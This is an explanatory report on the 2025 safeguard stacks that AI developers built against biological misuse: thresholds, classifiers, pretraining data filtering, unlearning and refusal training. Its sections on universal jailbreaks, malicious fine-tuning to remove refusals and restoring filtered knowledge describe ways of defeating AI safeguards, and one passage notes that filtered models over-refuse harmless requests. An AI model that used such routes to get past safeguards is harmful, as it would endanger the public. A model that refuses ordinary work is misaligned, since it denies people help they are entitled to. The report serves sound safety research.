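# How AI developers layered their safeguards against biological misuse in 2025, and how far the layers can be checked

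## The threat, the capability thresholds and what the safeguards had to achieve

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, learn biology from the scientific papers, books and online discussion in their training data. Much of this biology is dual-use, meaning that it serves medicine and research but could also serve a weapon. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI released models so capable in biology that the developers could no longer rule out real help to someone making a biological weapon. They responded by placing several safeguards around each model at once. Such a set, which ranges from the choice of training data to the banning of users, is called a safeguard stack. It follows the principle of defence in depth, in which each safeguard can stop what an earlier one let through.

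Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a policy that names capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. Each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether its models have reached them. When OpenAI announced such a decision in July 2025, the newsletter Transformer wrote that humanity was "relying on the good graces of AI companies", as quoted in Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025).

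### How a model could help an attacker

A great deal of information about pathogens is already online. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argues that the web is also full of contradictory and misleading material, and that no website helps a reader whose procedure has just failed. A good enough model can sort the reliable material from the unreliable, supply tacit knowledge (know-how that practitioners seldom write down) and respond to the user's own results. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) adds that a model could speed up a weapons project by automatically compiling scattered knowledge, which would shorten bottlenecks.

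Developers worry more about biological weapons than other weapons because an infection can spread far beyond its first target. Anthropic notes that cheaper DNA synthesis, standard reagent kits and widely available laboratory equipment have also lowered the material barriers. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 2025) describes physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials as a remaining barrier, though not an absolute one.

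An agent, a model that can carry out a chain of actions by itself, extends this help. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent can browse the web, run code and write reports. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI's account of the product's tests and safeguards, reports the impressions of seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity. Before the release, each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse their requests. They thought it could cut days of research to minutes, especially for graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. It also gave wrong details that could set a semi-experienced user back by months and cost thousands of dollars. The experts feared a resourceful novice who would keep going despite such errors.

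Impressions of this kind do not measure uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with the model than with other tools such as web search. Anthropic ran a controlled trial to measure it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, another also had Claude with its safeguards removed, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The online primer *Claude 4* gives the scores from Anthropic's system card as 25% for the internet group and 63% for the group with Claude Opus 4, each plus or minus 13 points, a gain of 2.53 times. Anthropic had set 2.8 times as the limit for its ordinary safeguards, and it judged the result too close to that limit to rule the danger out. The error margins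 support this judgement, because with both scores at the edges of their margins, the ratio could be anywhere from about 1.3 to above 6.

Having a written plan is still far from being able to carry it out in a laboratory. In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot in which eight people carried out basic laboratory protocols. It saw no uplift from Claude, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. The company took the strong results as a hint that tacit knowledge may be a weaker barrier than many biologists suppose. The pilot was too small and its protocols too simple to settle the question either way.

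Outside analysts were also unsure. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed eight developers' biological tests for the research group Epoch AI. They found no strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to make biological weapons. Most public question sets had become too easy to show differences between strong models, and developers published too little detail about their private tests for readers to interpret the results. In its system card, for instance, Anthropic put "significant additional risk" at five times the internet group's score. On a baseline of 25%, that would be 125%, and Anthropic did not say whether scores could go that high. Sceptics could add that written tests do not measure hand skills or access to a laboratory, but Ho and Berg argued that expert virologists do not seem to rank hand skills above the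 other obstacles, and that many people already have access to suitable facilities. They concluded that the danger was plausible and hard to rule out, and that Anthropic's precaution was largely justified.

### Why the developers expected weeks of use

AI developers based their 2025 safeguards on a shared picture of how an attack would go. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes making a biological weapon as prone to failure and requiring extensive knowledge and skill, often with one or more steps at which most attempts would stall. A beginner who meets repeated obstacles has to keep coming back for advice. The company drew this view from Deloitte, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and a workshop of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic expects dozens of queries, spread over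 weeks if not months.

OpenAI came to much the same estimate by mapping how an attacker might acquire or modify a known respiratory virus. It worked with outside experts to list dozens of tactics and techniques, then marked the critical steps. A step counted as critical if an attacker who failed there would have to give up or lose a lot of time, if it recurred across several kinds of attacker, and if AI could play a central part in completing it. OpenAI planned for both novices and experts, and expected that both would have to probe the model persistently for weeks or months. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) gives no number of queries, but the company also expected a long process with many interactions, and it pointed out that each further interaction gives the defender another chance to notice the attacker.

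The three companies' agreement is less independent, and so weaker evidence, than it looks, because SecureBio advised both Anthropic and OpenAI. None of the three published its full threat model, for fear of guiding an attacker, so outside readers can see the conclusion but not most of the reasoning behind it.

### The thresholds and the precautionary decisions

Anthropic calls its threshold CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it when it can significantly help individuals or groups with a basic background in science or engineering to obtain, produce or deploy such weapons. OpenAI's equivalent is High capability in biology and chemistry. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines this as the ability to give "novice" actors (people with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical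 threats. Google DeepMind's equivalent is CBRN Uplift Level 1. In the version that applied in August 2025, which the company later revised, a model reached this level if it could give a "low-resourced actor" significant help with dual-use scientific protocols and thereby substantially increase that actor's ability to cause a mass casualty event.

All three thresholds describe a person of modest means whom a model makes much more dangerous, but they use different baselines. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, Anthropic counts harm beyond what attackers could have done with the tools of 2023, and Google DeepMind compares with using no generative AI. They also differ on the scale of harm. Google DeepMind's threshold specifies mass casualties. OpenAI sets the scale in its general definition of severe harm, which is thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds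 of billions of dollars in economic losses. Anthropic's wording includes no number. A model could therefore be above one company's threshold and below another's even if the companies agree on what it can do.

Anthropic acted first. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of deployment and security standards it had never applied before. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had stayed far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold to need only the ordinary safeguards. Opus 4 did clearly better on several test tasks, and some outside testers told Anthropic that it behaved in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tried. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the threshold, but it explained at the launch that its policy also requires the higher standard when it has yet to determine that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold. In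 TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said the company could not rule out that the model would help a novice terrorist, someone like Timothy McVeigh, make a far more destructive weapon.

OpenAI warned in June that its coming models would probably reach the High threshold. On 17 July it treated ChatGPT agent as High, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice. OpenAI explained that earlier models were already close to the threshold, and that a series of small improvements can take a model past it without any single test showing when that happened.

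Google DeepMind followed on 1 August with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini built for long reasoning. The company uses an alert threshold, set so that a model should reach it before reaching the capability level itself. Eight internal and seven external experts worked through attack scenarios and estimated that the model gave substantial uplift over web search in some parts of the process. Google DeepMind therefore declared that the model had reached the alert threshold. It left open whether the model had also reached the capability level, and added safeguards in the meantime.

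xAI's course was less formal. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, names no threshold that the model had crossed. It reports expert-level biology, with 60% to 71% on a test of virology troubleshooting where human experts average 22.1%, and gives this as the reason for new filters on biological requests across all of the company's products.

The blogger Zach Stein-Perlman argues that these decisions changed what a developer has to prove. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025), he distinguishes two arguments for releasing a model, that it lacks dangerous abilities or that it is safe despite having them. Companies relied on the first argument until May 2025. Once they could no longer rule out dangerous abilities, the case for release depended on the safeguards. He found the evidence for these safeguards reasonable at OpenAI and especially at Anthropic,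 nearly absent at Google DeepMind and dubious at xAI.

Anthropic reserved the right to drop this precaution and return Opus 4 to its ordinary safeguards if further tests showed the model to be below CBRN-3. In February 2026, the company adopted a new version of its policy that, according to the summary *RSP Evaluations*, puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds.

### What each developer set out to achieve

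Anthropic's policy requires safeguards that make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous capability. Anthropic considered and rejected two strict readings of this requirement, that safeguards must close every route to harm or that they must never fail on the routes they cover. It argued that nobody can reliably quantify the risk, because there are no real-world statistics on AI-assisted weapons, and that providing for monitoring and quick repairs, as the policy does, already implies that some attacks will get through. It chose the qualitative goal of identifying the most likely paths by which AI could help someone obtain a weapon and placing significant obstacles along them.

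As a rough estimate, the company expected powerful, publicly known methods of defeating the safeguards to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten, or three to six days a month. If an attacker needs steady help for weeks, such interrupted access would be a serious nuisance. It would matter much less to someone who can wait for a gap and get everything in an afternoon.

OpenAI's standard is that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, in the judgement of an internal Safety Advisory Group whose recommendations go to the company's leadership. For ChatGPT agent OpenAI supported this with three claims:

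- Robustness: with the safeguards in place, users cannot cause severe harm along the routes in the threat model.
- Enforcement: if harmful help gets through all the same, the company will detect it and respond before severe harm follows.
- Access control: security measures further reduce the chance that someone steals a version of the model that does not refuse.

OpenAI's claim of robustness is stronger than anything Anthropic promised, though elsewhere in the same document OpenAI accepted that someone might discover an unknown way around the safeguards after launch. OpenAI also narrowed its claim about access. In its April 2025 framework, the corresponding argument was that the people who gain access to a model will not use it to cause severe harm, which would be hard to maintain for a product open to the paying public. The July version concerns theft. The framework also allows OpenAI to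 lower its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise, that OpenAI announces the change, and that it stays more protective than the other developer.

Google DeepMind relied on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a given use. Its internal Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the case before launch, but the company did not publish it. The Google DeepMind card states a modest aim by comparison, which is to make it substantially harder for attackers to extract harmful information, and easier to catch those who try. xAI aimed to have its models decline requests that show clear intent to cause serious harm, and to filter out detailed help with the critical steps towards a biological or chemical weapon. It concluded that Grok 4 posed a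 low overall risk of malicious use.

### Universal jailbreaks, and what the long-use assumption leaves out

A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past safeguards. Many work only for one question or one phrasing. A universal jailbreak works across most questions in a domain, which is so important because attackers are expected to use the model over a long period.

Even a safeguard that stops only one harmful request in ten can hinder an attacker who needs thirty answers. If each request succeeds or fails independently and the attacker never retries, the chance of getting all thirty is about 4%. Real attackers do retry, but each retry takes time and gives a monitor another chance to detect them. A universal jailbreak breaks the independence: once it works for one question, it will probably work for the next, so the attacker can stop experimenting. Anthropic observed that such methods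 were public for most AI models of the time and took little skill to use. It therefore aimed its new measures at "highly effective" universal jailbreaks, those that also leave the model's answers detailed and correct. OpenAI likewise called preventing universal jailbreaks the core of its work.

Anthropic stated that the ASL-3 measures do not aim to stop non-universal jailbreaks or the extraction of single facts that anyone can look up. Both exclusions follow from the threat model and are sensible if that model is right.

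The weakest part of this argument is its treatment of brief use. A novice might get a complete plan in a few sessions and then carry it out over months without the model. Anthropic raised this possibility itself, but had no confident view of how likely it was and provisionally left such attacks out of its main analysis. It thought sustained advice would be far more useful to someone with months to spend, and it expected the safeguards to reduce the risk from brief use too, though with less assurance. Some of the companies' own evidence suggests that brief use may be more useful than Anthropic assumed. The trial that brought Opus 4 so close to Anthropic's limit measured the gain in plans that people had only two days to write. Two SecureBio virologists who spent about ten hours with ChatGPT agent found that they could combine tasks and get background, experimental design and practical help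 from a single interaction. Users need to ask better models fewer questions, so the assumption that an attacker would need dozens of queries probably weakens with each generation.

The other gap is routes to a weapon that a company did not study. Anthropic conceded that its protection is weaker against routes it had not examined. At first, its new classifiers covered only biological weapons, although CBRN-3 also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. OpenAI built its detailed map around one kind of virus. An attacker might also ask only harmless-looking questions and piece the answers together. Anthropic thought this unlikely to work because it had designed its classifiers to catch such attempts. OpenAI pointed to a test in which novices gained no significant uplift from the product with its safeguards in place.

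### How developers measure a safeguard

Most figures that developers publish about single layers use a handful of measures. Suppose an evaluator collects 1,000 exchanges between users and a model to test how well a detector finds the harmful ones. The evaluator first needs a standard of harm. A common one is based on a helpful-only model, a version without refusals that the company uses internally to see what the model can do. In some of its tests, Anthropic counts a reply as harmful if it contains at least half of the relevant detail that the helpful-only model gives to the same question. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 exchanges meet this standard.

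The detector flags 40 exchanges, including 16 of the 20 harmful ones. Its recall, the share of harmful exchanges that it flags, is therefore 80%. Its precision, the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful, is 16 out of 40, or 40%. The other 24 flagged exchanges are harmless. These false positives make up about 2.4% of the 980 harmless exchanges.

These numbers depend heavily on the test set. If the same detector screened a million exchanges of which only 20 were harmful, it would still find about 16 of them, so its recall would be unchanged. But it would also raise roughly 24,500 false alarms, and fewer than one flag in a thousand would be correct. A precision figure from a test set with many difficult cases is therefore a poor guide to how many biologists a safeguard will obstruct in daily use, and a recall figure holds only for attacks that resemble those in the test.

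### The layers in order of action

The table lists the layers in order, from the making of the model to the company's response after misuse. It covers the documents each developer issued for the model in question and the filter training described in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (November 2025). "None described" means that these documents mention no such layer, though the company may still have had one.

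| Layer | Anthropic: Claude Opus 4 | OpenAI: ChatGPT agent | Google DeepMind: Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | xAI: Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | None described | None described | General safety filtering, not tied to weapons | General filtering for quality and safety |
| Safety training | Training to refuse harmful requests | Training to refuse weapons help and to withhold actionable dual-use detail | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning; unspecified model-level measures against weapons help | Training to refuse, reinforced by standing instructions in the system prompt |
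| Real-time checks | Constitutional classifiers on inputs and outputs | Topic classifier, then a reasoning monitor, on user messages, tool calls and outputs | Unspecified system-level measures, with rate limits | Model-based filters on inputs |
| Later review of traffic | Slower, more powerful classifiers | Automated scanning and human review | Automated flagging, then human review | None described |
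| Action against users | Enforcement of the usage policy | Bans; reports to police in extreme cases | Limiting or disabling of accounts | None described |
| Finding and repairing gaps | Bug bounty, threat intelligence, rapid retraining of classifiers | Bug bounty, outside monitoring, rapid remediation | Continual red teaming and rapid updates | Automated attacks used in training the filters (Grok 4.1) |
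| Exceptions for trusted users | Exemptions from classifiers after manual vetting | Trusted access programme in preparation | None described | None described |

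## Filtering biological hazards out of the training data

A language model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, when it learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. Pretraining data filtering removes chosen material from that collection beforehand so that the model never learns it. If the model never learned the dangerous material, even a successful jailbreak can extract little of it. Refusal training and output monitors, by contrast, leave dangerous knowledge in the model and try to keep it from reaching the user.

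Developers can also try to erase knowledge after pretraining, a technique known as unlearning. It has worked poorly so far. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) reports that the erased knowledge tends to come back within several hundred steps of further training. The study, a joint project of the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, is the most detailed public test of filtering. It first appeared in August 2025, the same month Anthropic and OpenAI published their own results.

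### A filtering pipeline, step by step

O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of 1,273 questions on dual-use biology, as a harmless stand-in for real weapons instructions. Their examples of what to remove were 24,453 scientific papers on the same subjects, and their examples of what to keep were 66,360 papers on general biology. The test's developers had published both collections.

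The first pass is a word search. The researchers used a language model to extract technical terms that are rare in ordinary writing from 15,231 of the hazard-related papers. They kept a term only if these papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences, which left 6,178 terms. The search flags any document that contains two or more of them. It takes little compute because it doesn't use an AI model, and it immediately cleared about 92% of the pretraining documents. On a test set that included web pages, it flagged 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but these made up only 44% of all the documents it flagged.

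The second pass is a classifier, a small language model that the researchers trained on 198,184 labelled documents. It reads each flagged document and estimates the probability that it covers the unwanted subjects. The researchers set the cut-off at about 1%, so even a low probability is enough to remove a document. The classifier reads long documents in chunks, and the whole document is removed if any chunk exceeds the cut-off.

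The removed documents came mostly from the scientific part of the collection. To keep the share of science roughly constant, the researchers replaced them with documents that the word search had flagged but the classifier had cleared. They then trained models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Training used 550 billion tokens, or word fragments, per model. The first 500 billion came from the web, and the last 50 billion came from a mix with more scientific papers and worked questions.

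The researchers compared an unfiltered model with two main filtered variants. The strict filter used the word search alone and removed every document it flagged, 8.42% of those in the main stage and 9.36% in the final one. The looser filter did the same in the main stage but added the classifier in the final stage, where it removed only 4.96%. The looser filter added 0.61% to the computation needed for training. Running the classifier over both stages would raise this to 0.83%, so the extra computation is not a serious reason for a large developer to skip filtering.

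### What the filtered models no longer knew

A model can beat chance on WMDP-Bio without knowing any biology, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. The researchers therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models could all answer correctly from the answer options alone. They also ran a version that hides the options from the model and checks which of the four answers it assigns the highest probability when each is scored separately.

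| Model | WMDP-Bio, options shown | WMDP-Bio, options hidden | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strict filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Looser filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

Both filtered models scored close to chance when the answer options were hidden. When the options were shown, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance, though this may partly reflect general skill at multiple-choice tests. The strict filter was not clearly better than the looser one, and gaps of a point or two between single training runs are probably noise. Filtering hardly changed the models' general ability.

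These are good results, but the test favoured the filter. The researchers built their word list and classifier from the same collection of papers that had supplied the test questions, so the filter targeted the material the test covered. A developer worried about real weapons knowledge would have to decide for itself what to remove, and would probably miss more. The models were also weak to begin with. The unfiltered one got fewer than half of the questions right, and its makers stopped adding training once it reached 50% on the full public test.

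### How well the ignorance lasts

Some companies publish a model's weights, its full set of parameters, for anyone to download. Anyone with a copy can then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on text they choose. To imitate an attacker, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the hazard-related papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training better than models protected by circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing when a forbidden subject comes up. The researchers reported a more than tenfold improvement over such post-training methods. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the hazards.

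The researchers also tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning on the 80,000 removed documents that the classifier had scored as most suspicious. This restored less knowledge than fine-tuning on the same quantity of scientific papers. They expected the difference to shrink for an attacker who had everything the filter removed.

The researchers acknowledged that 10,000 steps is not much, since anyone able to run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They considered it harder to find good text to train on, and noted that WMDP cost over $200,000 to make, though that sum also paid for test questions. This obstacle would matter much more to the people with modest resources described in the developers' capability thresholds than to a government.

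The researchers also mixed false biology into the training data of a filtered model, hoping this would make it harder to teach the model correct biology later than filtering alone would. They found no convincing benefit, and the false documents raised the model's score on some tests.

### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic ran its own test on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) material. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways of spotting harmful documents, ranging from a search for the names of dangerous things to a large model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) that followed written rules. The researchers ranked most of them by F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 0.96, but running it on a whole pretraining collection would have been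 far too expensive. They instead chose a much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, which scored 0.94.

The ranking was a poor guide to how well the filters worked in training. When the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second check on the small model's choices, the resulting filter scored 0.96 on the ranking test but did not reduce harmful knowledge. The trained model's score for that knowledge rose slightly. The researchers suspected that the synthetic documents in the test differed too much from real web pages. Developers usually report a classifier's score on a test set, but a high score does not guarantee that the filter will reduce harmful knowledge.

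The small model alone did better, cutting accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, each plus or minus 0.4 points, with no significant loss on general knowledge, code, prose, mathematics, or ordinary chemistry and biology. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points above chance, which Anthropic calls a 33% reduction. On the same scale, the filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed 42% to 50% with the answer options shown and at least 84% with them hidden. The comparison is rough because the models and questions differed, but Anthropic's effect was clearly smaller.

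The starting score of 33.7% also means that the unfiltered model had very little knowledge of the subject. Anthropic described the model only as medium-sized and gave no figure for the share of text removed. Chen and colleagues left resistance to fine-tuning for later work and did not say whether any released Claude model had been trained on data filtered this way.

### Does filtering hold up in larger models?

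All these models are far smaller than flagship models, and there are reasons to expect filtering to work less well on larger ones. A larger model learns more from each example, so a few documents that slip past the filter could teach it a good deal. It may also be better at inferring the missing facts from general biology.

The best evidence so far, however, suggests that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge because models of this size are too weak to show any dangerous ability. They compared removing whole documents with removing single tokens, which takes out a medical phrase and keeps the rest of the page. When their largest model was trained on document-filtered data, an unfiltered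 model could predict medical text equally well with about a thirtieth of the computing power used to train it. With token filtering, the fraction was less than a seven-thousandth. Both fractions shrank as the models grew.

Their fine-tuning results are less encouraging for document filtering, the approach that EleutherAI and Anthropic used. In a model with 1.8 billion parameters, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to undo token removal as to undo a leading unlearning method. Undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many, far below the tenfold advantage reported in *Deep Ignorance*. The two studies differ in subject, measure and the method they compared filtering with, so they do not flatly contradict each other, but the tenfold advantage should not be assumed to hold for filtering in general. Larger models also needed less fine-tuning, relative to their original training,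 to recover the missing knowledge.

Work in 2026 has tried to make the missing knowledge harder to restore. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered the data and also trained the model, at intervals during pretraining, to become worse at predicting the unwanted text. At one billion parameters, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as many tokens as after filtering alone to bring the model's grasp of medical text up to that of an unfiltered model. This study also used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous biology.

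Filtering is already standard for models that learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of prose. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives two examples. The makers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the makers of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins. Both did so before anyone had tested how well filtering resists tampering in such models.

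### OpenAI's open-weight models and the worst case

OpenAI had a pressing reason to filter the training data for its two gpt-oss models, whose weights it released in August 2025. Once the weights are public, the company can no longer monitor conversations, ban users or withdraw the models. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", using CBRN filters first built for GPT-4o. OpenAI also cut several biology datasets roughly in half.

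The only published evidence on the effect concerns the halving of biology data. OpenAI's o4-mini was trained without this cut and matched gpt-oss on general tests, so gpt-oss should have done worse than o4-mini in biology if the cut had worked. It did not do worse after OpenAI had trained both models to stop refusing. This is little evidence about the CBRN filter, because OpenAI says it applied such filtering to o4-mini too. But it suggests that reducing the data on a subject achieves much less than removing it, which makes sense if a model can learn a fact from the half that remains.

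OpenAI then tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build such a model from scratch. In a process they call malicious fine-tuning, they first rewarded the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. Next they trained it to use a web browser and to solve biology problems, including laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors.

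The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below OpenAI's o3 on all of the company's own biology tests except one, where it scored one point higher. It was also worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols. On four tests from SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and about three to five points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with browsing. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High threshold, and the *gpt-oss model card* reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded the same about the fine-tuned gpt-oss.

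This is a far better test than counting how often the released model refuses, and outsiders reviewed it. The *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for catastrophic risks, lists 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of them, and METR believed OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six that it considered most urgent.

Two things weaken the conclusion. The baseline was already close to a dangerous level, since OpenAI had described its models in April as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. And the attackers in the exercise never trained the model on the documents that the filter had removed, which is the most obvious way to undo a filter. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that this might raise the model's abilities further. They also warned that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the open models before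 it, could eventually reach a dangerous level.

### What the 2025 model cards claim

The experiments show what filtering can do, but developers disclosed very little about whether it protected their flagship models of 2025. The clearest claim for any closed model is a single line in OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) about removing sensitive content that could enable CBRN proliferation. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes only general filtering of the training data, even though the company did treat that model as High. Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think also lists conditional pretraining, which labels text during training without removing it.

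| Model and month of release | What the developer says about filtering |
|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini, April | Aimed at CBRN content |
| Claude Opus 4, May | None in Anthropic's safeguards reports; O'Brien and colleagues count the system card among documents that mention filtering for harmful content |
| ChatGPT agent, July | None described |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August | General safety filtering |
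| gpt-oss, August | Aimed at CBRN content, with a focus on biosecurity |
| GPT-5, August | General filtering of harmful or sensitive content, in the account of training data |
| Grok 4, card dated August | General filtering for quality and safety |

OpenAI was still using its GPT-4o filters for gpt-oss more than a year after it built them, and may well have used them in models whose cards do not mention the filters. But readers cannot give credit for a layer that nobody has described. EleutherAI noted in its summary of *Deep Ignorance* that no developer had explained its filtering method, how much data it removed or how this affected what the model could do. Stella Biderman, who leads EleutherAI, told Fortune (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025) that the companies "could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it". She attributed the secrecy to competition and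 worries about copyright.

In February 2026, Rathi and Radford still described the filtering at most leading laboratories as basic. Measuring a filter's effect properly would require training a second model on unfiltered data, which is cheap at 6.9 billion parameters and very expensive for a flagship model. But a developer could publish the share of text removed and the filter's error rates at almost no cost.

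### Strict or loose, open or closed

A filter with a lower cut-off catches more hazardous documents but also removes more ordinary science. When EleutherAI's team raised the cut-off from about 1% to 50%, so that the classifier removed only documents it rated more likely than not to be hazardous, the share removed from the main stage fell to 0.94%.

Samples of what the looser filter removed show that filtering would make models less useful for medical work. They include a review of whether infections cause Crohn's disease, a study of blood cells from hepatitis B patients and an encyclopedia entry on combining antibiotics. The filter also removed some articles by mistake, such as one about a college basketball tournament that COVID-19 had cut short and another about oil prices. O'Brien and colleagues concede that their false-positive rate is probably high. The loss barely affects their average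 scores because general tests include few questions about infectious disease. Anthropic found that chemistry and biology abilities declined first when its filter became too aggressive.

Filtering the training data also affects every user alike. A company can exempt a vetted vaccine laboratory from its classifiers, but it cannot give the laboratory access to knowledge the model never learned unless it trains a second model. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" for this reason. It describes an alternative, developed with the research company AE Studio, that directs what a model learns about virology or another chosen subject into a separate module. The developer can delete the module for the public and keep it for trusted users. In tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting the module removed the knowledge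 about as well as filtering did, and was about as hard to reverse by fine-tuning. Anthropic has not used the method in any Claude product, and it cautions that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them.

Filtering can also affect the next layer, refusal training. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to decline medical questions and answer all others. The model with medical tokens removed from its data learned this well, refusing medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model. But the model with whole documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. A developer that filters by document, as in all the biological experiments above, should check whether its model refuses harmless requests.

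The case for filtering is strongest for models with open weights, because few other safeguards still work after release. A company that keeps its weights private has other safeguards to rely on, and any harmless text its filter removes by mistake can make the model less useful to its biologist customers. Filtering still gives the company some protection if the weights are stolen or a jailbreak defeats every other safeguard.

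### Text that the model can look up

Filtering protects only until someone supplies the missing information. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of hazard-related papers. Models answered them once from memory and once with the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered model, so filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to understand them when they were provided.

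Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models largely closed this gap, because it disrupts the model's processing of the subject even when the answer is in the prompt. The combination also resisted several other attacks better than either method alone. It failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the abstract, as did every other defence they tried. Someone with only a chat window cannot fine-tune the weights, so the failure matters most for open or stolen models.

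The open-book result is a serious problem for filtering when an agent can browse the web, because much of what a filter removes came from the web and the agent can retrieve it. OpenAI's tests suggest that browsing helps. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the biology gains from malicious fine-tuning to the loss of refusals and to browsing. On a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, browsing raised o3's score by 7% but did not raise the score of the smaller o4-mini. A heavily filtered model might gain more from browsing because it has more to look up.

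However, the open-book test probably overstates the damage. It gave the model the one passage that contained the answer, and the questions were designed to be trivial for anyone holding that passage. A real agent has to know what to search for, tell good sources from bad ones and combine many of them. Developers fear that novices will turn to a model for these tasks, and a model with no grounding in the field should be worse at them. How much worse is unknown, because none of these experiments tested a filtered model as an agent on the open web. Until one does, it is safer to assume that filtering an agent's training data would hinder an attacker but not stop them.

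Filtering also gives monitors more chances to detect an attacker. An unfiltered model can answer from memory in a single reply, but a filtered agent has to run searches and open pages to find the same information. OpenAI's monitors for ChatGPT agent check such tool calls as well as the conversation.

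## Training the model to decline or to answer safely

Filtering limits the knowledge a model acquires, and safety training, which comes after pretraining, shapes how the model responds when someone asks for that knowledge. The developer has to turn its threat model into rules about individual answers and then train the model to follow them. OpenAI has published the most about how it does both.

### Three classes of biological content

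For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI sorted material related to biological threats into classes and named three as the most important. A monitor that checks the model's replies uses the same classes.

| Class | What it covers | What OpenAI trained the model to do |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weaponization | Help that belongs to weapons work and is unlikely to have a legitimate use, such as evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders | Refuse |
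| High-risk dual-use biology | Help that would meaningfully enable someone to design, modify, grow, stabilise or deploy a self-replicating biological agent | Withhold actionable detail and stay general |
| Low-risk dual-use biology | General explanations that would not directly equip anyone to run experiments or obtain materials | Explain in general terms |

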